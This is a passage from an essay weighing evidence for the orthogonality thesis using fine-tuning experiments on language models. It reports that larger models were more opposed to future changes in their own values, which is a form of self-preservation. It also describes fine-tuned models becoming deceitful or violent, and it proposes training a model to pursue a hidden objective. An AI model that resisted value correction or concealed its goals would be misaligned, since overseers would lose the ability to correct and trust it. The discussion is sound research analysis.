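Mazeika's team also tried to give a model preferences of their choosing. They used AI to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on real profiles from the US census, and recorded which outcomes the assembly preferred. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to make the same choices. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent, so it followed its new preferences slightly less consistently than its old ones.

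This is evidence that developers can deliberately change a model's stated preferences, but the change they needed was small. The model already agreed with the assembly almost three-quarters of the time, and the target was ordinary human opinions. Agreement about outcomes also doesn't measure general capability, and given Zhou and Ackerman's results, the model might not work any harder for its new preferences.

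A better test of the thesis would be to train a model to pursue a strange objective and reward it for hiding that objective. The experimenter would then test its general skills and check whether it still pursued the objective in new tasks where doing so wasn't rewarded. If it did pursue the objective and its skills were intact, that would be much better evidence of a capable agent with a final goal that its ordinary answers didn't reveal.

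### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of the orthogonality thesis can say that a short period of fine-tuning changes a model's values and leaves most of its skills intact. Sceptics can say that language models get their values and skills from the same human writing, so the two aren't independent in practice. Both can be right. Almost every capable model might acquire a dislike of violence from its training data, which would help us predict what an ordinary model will be like. But 40 steps of fine-tuning might still remove that dislike from some models, which would show that their capability doesn't depend on it.

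The sceptic has a better argument based on the values the altered models ended up with. They became deceitful, bigoted or violent, all of which are common in human writing, and the assembly's opinions were human too. These experiments moved models within the range of human values, so they can't rule out that a model with skills learned from human text must keep some human motives. If so, people might be able to build a capable malicious agent this way, but not a capable agent that cared only about paperclips. The buildability claim would then hold for such goals only if another method worked, though the weak form could still be true.

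The evidence is also limited because each model became capable before its conduct changed. It is enough for the buildability claim, which requires only that some method works. But it doesn't show that a model could have learned the same skills if it had started with the altered values.

### Morality that nobody programmed

Trained models can develop moral views that nobody wrote into them. Mazeika's team found that more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. If this trend continued, it would be a reason to expect more capable models to have this view, but it wouldn't contradict the thesis, because it wouldn't show that they must have it. Intelligence may not be the source of the view, since the models learned from people who mostly share it. A less welcome finding from the same study was that larger models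 were more opposed to future changes in their own values.

A more ambitious argument is that any agent with a goal has to rank its options and decide which risks are justified, and that this is already a simple kind of moral reasoning. An agent with thousands of competing goals would have to do a lot of this reasoning, so it might be slow to do anything drastic.

The first part of this argument uses the word "moral" too broadly. A burglar ranks windows and decides which risks are worth taking, but that doesn't make him care any more about the people in the house. Someone who makes the argument can concede that the final goal may still be arbitrary, which leaves a defender of the thesis little to dispute. The suggestion about many competing goals is more interesting, but it is about how to build a cautious AI and doesn't imply that every intelligent AI will be cautious.

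### Other goals and more capable models

No number of successful experiments can prove a claim about every tractable goal. If developers trained a hundred models to have a hundred different political outlooks, we could reasonably expect training to work for another outlook, but we would have learned much less about whether a model could have goals that concern only the digits of pi.

Extrapolating to more capable systems is also risky. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, someone who trained only small models on insecure code might have concluded that the effect hardly existed, then found it in models ten times larger. Similarly, an unusual goal might reduce capability too little to measure in today's models but by a large amount in a superintelligence, or the reverse.

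An experiment could at least look for a trend as agents get larger. Researchers could train agents of several sizes towards a variety of goals, some very odd, using the same amount of computation for each goal at a given size. They would then measure how much worse each agent did at achieving its own goal than a similar agent did at the same job on instructions. If this handicap shrank with size, for example from 8 per cent in the small agents to 4 per cent in the medium ones and 2 per cent in the large ones, the strong form would look more plausible. A growing handicap would cast serious doubt on it. Either trend could still change beyond the largest agent tested, for instance if further progress required an ability that none of the agents had yet needed.
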